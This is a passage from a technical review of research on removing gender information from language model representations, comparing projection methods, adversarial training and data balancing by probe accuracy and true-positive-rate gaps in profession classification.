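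Ravfogel and colleagues make the fairest direct comparison, using the same data and base model for both approaches. Deleting one direction with RLACE gave almost the same profession accuracy as the non-linear adversary but hid gender far better. A projection would probably still do better than an adversary on new biographies, since gender accuracy after LEACE was only 68.5% in Naowarat and colleagues' stricter test. The main limitation is that the 2022 paper reports just one set-up for each kind of adversary, and the tweet experiments show that λ and the number of adversaries can affect the results.

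Akbari and colleagues used the same ten probes to compare Obliviator with other methods for fine-tuned BERT, including INLP and AdS, a form of adversarial training. The best of the other methods left gender accuracy about 14 points above the baseline. The comparison didn't include RLACE or LEACE, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training hides gender from non-linear probes better than those projections do.

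The two approaches can also be combined by fitting a projection to an adversarially trained model. The 2022 results don't include this combination. Testing it would show whether adversarial training leaves less gender information that non-linear probes can detect after the projection removes the linear part.

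## Whether removing gender makes the predictions fairer

Removing gender usually makes profession predictions somewhat fairer, but a gender probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show how much. In fine-tuned BERT, deleting one direction from the vectors reduced a probe's accuracy to chance but left most of the gap between women and men. In another experiment, researchers roughly halved the gap without altering the vectors, by changing only the biographies used to train the last layer.

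### Readable gender and unequal errors

A gender probe tests whether a vector contains information about gender, while the TPR gap measures whether the classifier recognises women and men in the same profession equally often. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) draws a similar distinction between two standards of fairness. Demographic parity requires decisions to be independent of gender, so a classifier would have to label equal shares of women and men as nurses. Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, or a TPR gap of zero.

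These standards conflict when women and men have different jobs. Suppose again that 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses and everyone else is a surgeon. A classifier that makes no mistakes has no TPR gap, but anyone can guess gender from its predictions with 80% accuracy.

Completely removing gender has the opposite effect, because the classifier must then label the same share of women and men as nurses. Suppose it labels half of each group, which allows as much overall accuracy as any other share. At best, it correctly labels 50 of the 80 nurses among every 100 women and all 20 of the nurses among every 100 men. The true positive rates are 62.5% for women and 100% for men, so removing gender produces a gap of −0.375.

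Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. A useful classifier can't both have the same error rates for women and men and label the same share of each as nurses. Let t be the share of nurses it labels correctly and f the share of surgeons it mislabels as nurses. If t and f are the same for women and men, it labels 0.8t + 0.2f of the women and 0.2t + 0.8f of the men as nurses. These shares are equal only if t = f, which would make the label unrelated to the person's real profession.

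Elazar and Goldberg argue that the standards coincide in their tweet data, where every combination of label and attribute is equally common. Balanced data make this possible but don't guarantee it. Suppose half of each gender are nurses, and a classifier labels every woman correctly but only 60% of the men in each profession. It labels half of each gender as nurses, so gender can't be predicted from its labels, but the TPR gap is 40 points.

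*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that for any two different, non-redundant tasks, no representation can both allow accurate classifiers for each task and guarantee that every classifier built on it has equal error rates across groups.

The last layer also affects the gap. Its weights can be perpendicular to the difference between the average vectors for women and men in the same profession, in which case the vectors encode gender but the average score is the same for both.

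Projection can even create a gap in accuracy between men and women. In the fine-tuned version of the nurse and surgeon example, the second coordinate separates nurses from surgeons almost perfectly, whatever their gender. After mean projection, the best cut-off misclassifies about 10% of female nurses and male surgeons but hardly any male nurses or female surgeons. Real classifiers usually have the opposite bias and do better on women in professions where women are common.

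### TPR gaps after RLACE, INLP and adversarial training

Ravfogel and colleagues measured the gaps for the same models they used to test gender removal. The last column gives the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women.

| Model and removal method | Reported RMS gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no removal | 0.029 | 0.840 |
| Frozen, RLACE, 1 direction | 0.020 | 0.463 |
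| Frozen, RLACE, 50 directions | 0.021 | 0.426 |
| Frozen, INLP, 1 direction | 0.028 | 0.779 |
| Frozen, INLP, 50 directions | 0.022 | 0.338 |
| Fine-tuned, no removal | 0.026 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned, RLACE, 1 direction | 0.022 | 0.705 |
| Fine-tuned, RLACE, 100 directions | 0.024 | 0.658 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 1 direction | 0.026 | 0.820 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 100 directions | 0.021 | 0.579 |
| Fine-tuned with a linear adversary | 0.026 | 0.803 |
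| Fine-tuned with a non-linear adversary | 0.024 | 0.707 |

RLACE reduced gender accuracy to about chance in both models, but it had a much smaller effect on fairness in the fine-tuned model. The proportion of the variation in the gaps explained by the share of women (the squared correlation) fell from 71% to 21% in the frozen model, but only from 67% to 50% in the fine-tuned model.

The reported gaps are suspiciously small. Two other studies of frozen BERT on the same dataset imply root-mean-square gaps between 0.15 and 0.18. The square root of the reported 0.029 is 0.17, so the 2022 figures are probably mean squares. If so, removing one direction with RLACE lowered the root-mean-square gap from 0.170 to 0.141 (17%) in the frozen model and from 0.161 to 0.148 (8%) in the fine-tuned one. These reductions are about half those calculated from the reported figures.

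A likely reason for the weaker effect is that RLACE, like mean projection, is designed to equalise the overall averages for women and men. After fine-tuning, the difference between those averages mostly reflects the different jobs women and men hold, whereas the TPR gap depends on differences between women and men in the same job. In the nurse and surgeon example, mean projection shrinks the difference within each profession by 71% before fine-tuning but by only 5% afterwards.

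With the other methods, too, hiding gender better doesn't reliably make predictions fairer. After 100 INLP steps on the fine-tuned model, a probe could still predict gender better than chance, but the correlation was lower than with RLACE. The non-linear adversary lowered the correlation about as much as RLACE did, even though new probes identified gender 98% of the time. This correlation varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.079. The linear adversary barely changed either measure. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between readable gender and the TPR gap is "not clear-cut" and needs further study.

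### Projections fitted within each profession

Haghighatkhah and colleagues reduced the gap much more by fitting a separate mean projection for each of the 28 professions. Each projection removes the difference between the average vectors of women and men in that profession. On frozen BERT, this cut the root-mean-square gap by 52%, to 0.083. INLP with 300 classifiers, also fitted separately for each profession, cut it by 64%, to 0.065.

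The larger number of deleted directions probably doesn't explain the improvement. Deleting 50 directions with RLACE reduced the gap no more than deleting one, so which directions a method deletes seems to matter more than how many. Profession accuracy was 75.2% after the mean projections and 74.7% after INLP. In the experiments that introduced INLP, frozen BERT without removal reached about 81%.

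This fits the argument by He and colleagues for equalising averages within each class of the task label. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues used only a frozen model. The same experiment would be more informative on fine-tuned BERT, where projections based on the overall averages are least suited to reducing the gap.

### Changing the training data

Orgad and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa fairer by changing the biographies used for fine-tuning. Scrubbing removes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". Subsampling drops biographies, and oversampling repeats them, to balance the numbers of women and men in each profession. The test set was balanced too.

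They then froze each fine-tuned encoder and trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. If the debiasing had changed the encoder, the benefit should remain after this retraining. The table gives the average size of the gap in percentage points, which is their reported total divided by the number of professions, 28.

| Fine-tuning data | Gender compression | Gap | Gap with new last layer | Correlation with share of women | Correlation with new last layer |
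|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling reduced the gap most but hardly changed compression, and much of the bias returned when the last layer was retrained. Oversampling left the encoder worse than no debiasing. Scrubbing reduced the gap less than subsampling, but the reduction lasted. Orgad and colleagues call debiasing superficial if retraining the last layer undoes it, and they recommend measuring compression to detect this in advance. Models with higher compression do have larger gaps after retraining, but the gaps rise only from 7.1 to 9.3 points while compression increases fivefold.

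They argue that subsampling works because it removes the correlation between gender and profession from the training data, so using gender does little to improve the model's predictions. Scrubbing removes the most obvious clues to gender but leaves the correlation. A probe could still identify gender in 68.8% of scrubbed biographies. Even among nurses' biographies, the word "midwife" suggested a woman and "emergency" suggested a man.

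The researchers also trained a last layer on top of RoBERTa without fine-tuning the encoder. Training this layer on subsampled biographies instead of the original ones reduced the average gap from 11.0 to 5.8 points and the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. Both layers used the same encoder, so gender was equally readable from its vectors. This is the clearest evidence that a classifier can become fairer while the encoding of gender stays the same.

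Some of the remaining 5.8 points may be noise. If a test set has 50 women and 50 men in a profession and the classifier recognises 80% of each group on average, chance alone produces an average gap of about 6 points. Professions with few biographies of one gender therefore inflate the average. The low correlation with the share of women also suggests that the remaining gap mostly doesn't follow the usual stereotypes.

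Steed and colleagues found that balancing the biographies barely changed the pattern of gaps, which seems to contradict these results. But they had removed identifying pronouns from the text, so their model had less direct information about gender. Their correlations could also stay high even if all the gaps shrank.

### Leakage and fairness across eight methods

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared eight ways of training a profession classifier on top of frozen BERT. They trained a small network between BERT and the final prediction, then trained a non-linear probe to recover gender from that network's output. Here leakage means the probe's accuracy.

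Two of the methods, introduced in the same paper, use contrastive learning to pull together the vectors of people with the same profession while mixing those of women and men. One mixes the genders across the whole dataset, and the other mixes them within each profession. The Gate method instead gives the network each person's gender and uses balanced training to make it less likely to rely on misleading correlations.

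| Method | Profession accuracy | RMS gap, points | Gender leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 82.3% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Three adversaries | 81.9% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Gate | 83.7% | 9.6 | 100.0% |
| FairBatch, which changes how often each group is sampled | 82.2% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| EO-GLB, which changes the weight of each group's loss | 81.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| Contrastive, whole dataset | 82.1% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
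| Contrastive, within professions | 81.8% | 14.8 | 84.9% |

The contrastive methods hid gender best but didn't reduce the gap. Gate reduced it by about a third, even though the probe still recovered gender every time. On tweets labeled with the author's ethnicity, Gate lowered the gap from 38.8 to 9.9 points with 100% leakage, while the contrastive method for the whole dataset lowered it to 11.9 points with 54.2% leakage.

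Shen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between the two kinds of fairness on the biographies and 0.07 on the tweets. They calculated these from 20,000 simulated points for each of five groups of methods, based on five real runs per method. The simulated points add no evidence, and eight methods are too few to show that the true correlation is near zero. But the results for Gate and the contrastive methods do show that hiding gender is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair predictions.

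The results of the contrastive method that mixes women and men within each profession challenge the idea that removing differences between them within a profession reduces the gap. But the method may not have removed those differences, since the probe still recovered gender 84.9% of the time. Shen and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning struggles with many classes, and the version for the whole dataset did reduce the gap when they kept only two professions.

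### How far the two studies disagree

Shen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Orgad and colleagues' recommendation to use compression as an indicator of bias. But when Orgad and colleagues kept each model's own last layer, compression explained only about 5% of the variation in the size of the profession gaps. It explained 45% after they trained a new last layer for each model on the same original biographies. In a smaller replication with DeBERTa, a related encoder, the figure rose from zero to 20%.

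Shen and colleagues compare methods that train the last layer differently, which can hide any effect of the encoding. Retraining each method's last layer on the same data removes that difference. Encoded gender therefore seems to indicate how much bias a new last layer might pick up, but not how biased the current one is.

The strength of the relationship also depends on the task. In coreference resolution, compression explained 82% of the variation in the size of the gaps before retraining and 75% afterwards. Compression there was measured for the gender stereotypically associated with a profession, not the gender of a real person. That association is close to the bias itself, so a strong relationship is less surprising.

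Other comparisons have used different measures of a model's internal bias. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, 2022) studied 19 language models and found that internal measures don't necessarily correlate with fairness on practical tasks, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy data. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, 2023) argue that this is unsurprising, because a model's associations between groups and loaded words can be independent of how well it performs for each group.

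### Is the bias in the last layer?

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar propose that much of the bias in fine-tuned models comes from the classification layer rather than the encoder, and that future debiasing should concentrate on that layer. Their evidence is that gender compression falls sharply after fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because a probe can still identify gender about 96% of the time, and they didn't measure the classifier's errors or change the classification layer.

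The effect of gender on the average score depends on the last layer's weights and the difference in the vectors together, so the bias can't be cleanly divided between them. It is more practical to ask whether retraining the last layer is enough to close the gap. The results from Orgad and colleagues provide most of the comparison needed to answer that.

| Encoder | Gap, last layer trained on original data | Gap, last layer trained on subsampled data |
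|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on original data | 8.9 | Not measured |
| Fine-tuned on subsampled data | 7.7 | 5.7 |

The choice of encoder makes a difference of up to 3.3 points when the last layer is trained on the original data. When that layer is trained on balanced data, the pretrained encoder does about as well as the one fine-tuned on balanced biographies. This supports the practical part of the proposal, though both results may be close to the noise level.

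The missing experiment is to fine-tune an encoder on the original biographies, freeze it and train a new last layer on balanced ones. A gap of about 5.7 points would mean that retraining the last layer is enough, while a gap closer to 8.9 would mean that fine-tuning has mixed gender and profession in a way that a linear layer can't easily separate. Swapping the names and pronouns in the test biographies would also help distinguish the effect of those words from that of other differences between women's and men's biographies.

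Another useful test would be to keep the original data for the last layer and project out the gender differences within each profession. If that closed the gap equally well, users could change either the data or the vectors. Of the two, only balancing the data would leave gender readable to anyone else with access to the vectors.

### Internal and output bias in larger models

In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) studied three text-generating models with seven or eight billion weights each. They gave the models openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and recorded whether the continuation described a woman, a man or neither. They also measured how far each opening's vector lay along a gender direction, which they estimated from pairs such as "she" and "he".

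The researchers then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples intended to reduce gender bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the balance of female and male continuations for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17, where −1 means all male. The spread of professions along the gender direction shrank less and remained larger than along random directions. The bias returned when the researchers asked for descriptions that reflected the gender roles of the 1950s. Because they were requesting stereotypes, this shows that the model still encodes them, but not that it would use them unprompted.

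Deleting the gender direction from every token's vector at every layer tests whether the model uses that direction. Before fine-tuning, the deletion lowered Llama's bias score for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as much as fine-tuning did. In the fine-tuned model with the 1950s instruction, it lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.11. Unlike the probing results, this shows that the encoded information affects the output. But a model that never mentions gender would also score as unbiased, so some of the improvement may come from using fewer gendered words.

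The paper also reports that a profession's position along the gender direction correlates strongly with the gender in the model's continuations, and contrasts this result with earlier studies. However, it compares professions within one model, while Shen and colleagues compared methods and Cao and colleagues compared models. The openings that the model continues also don't indicate the person's gender, so the direction measures a stereotype. In the biographies, it mostly measures the gender of the person described, which a classifier may or may not use.

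Fine-tuning reduced Llama's bias from 0.28 to 0.08 in reading exercises for English learners, but not in bedtime stories. Deleting the gender direction from the original model reduced bias in both. In this case, the gender information that remained inside the model was a sign of bias that tests of its output had missed.

*A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models* (Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary BERT-large with a version debiased using counterfactual data. The researchers fine-tuned both models to predict which job candidates a recruiter would shortlist. For each input, they measured how similar the vector for "male" or "female" was to the vector for the job, then compared the distributions of these similarities for the two words. The maximum difference between the cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.26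 in the ordinary model to 0.13 in the debiased one for human resources, and from 0.52 to 0.16 for plumbers.

These smaller differences after fine-tuning suggest that some effects of debiasing the pretrained model can last, though the researchers trained only a few additional weights. In the ordinary model, "plumber" was unexpectedly closer to "female" than to "male", so similarity isn't a straightforward measure of stereotyping. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues don't report whether the debiased model shortlisted women and men more fairly, and they leave the link between these internal changes and fairer behaviour to future work.
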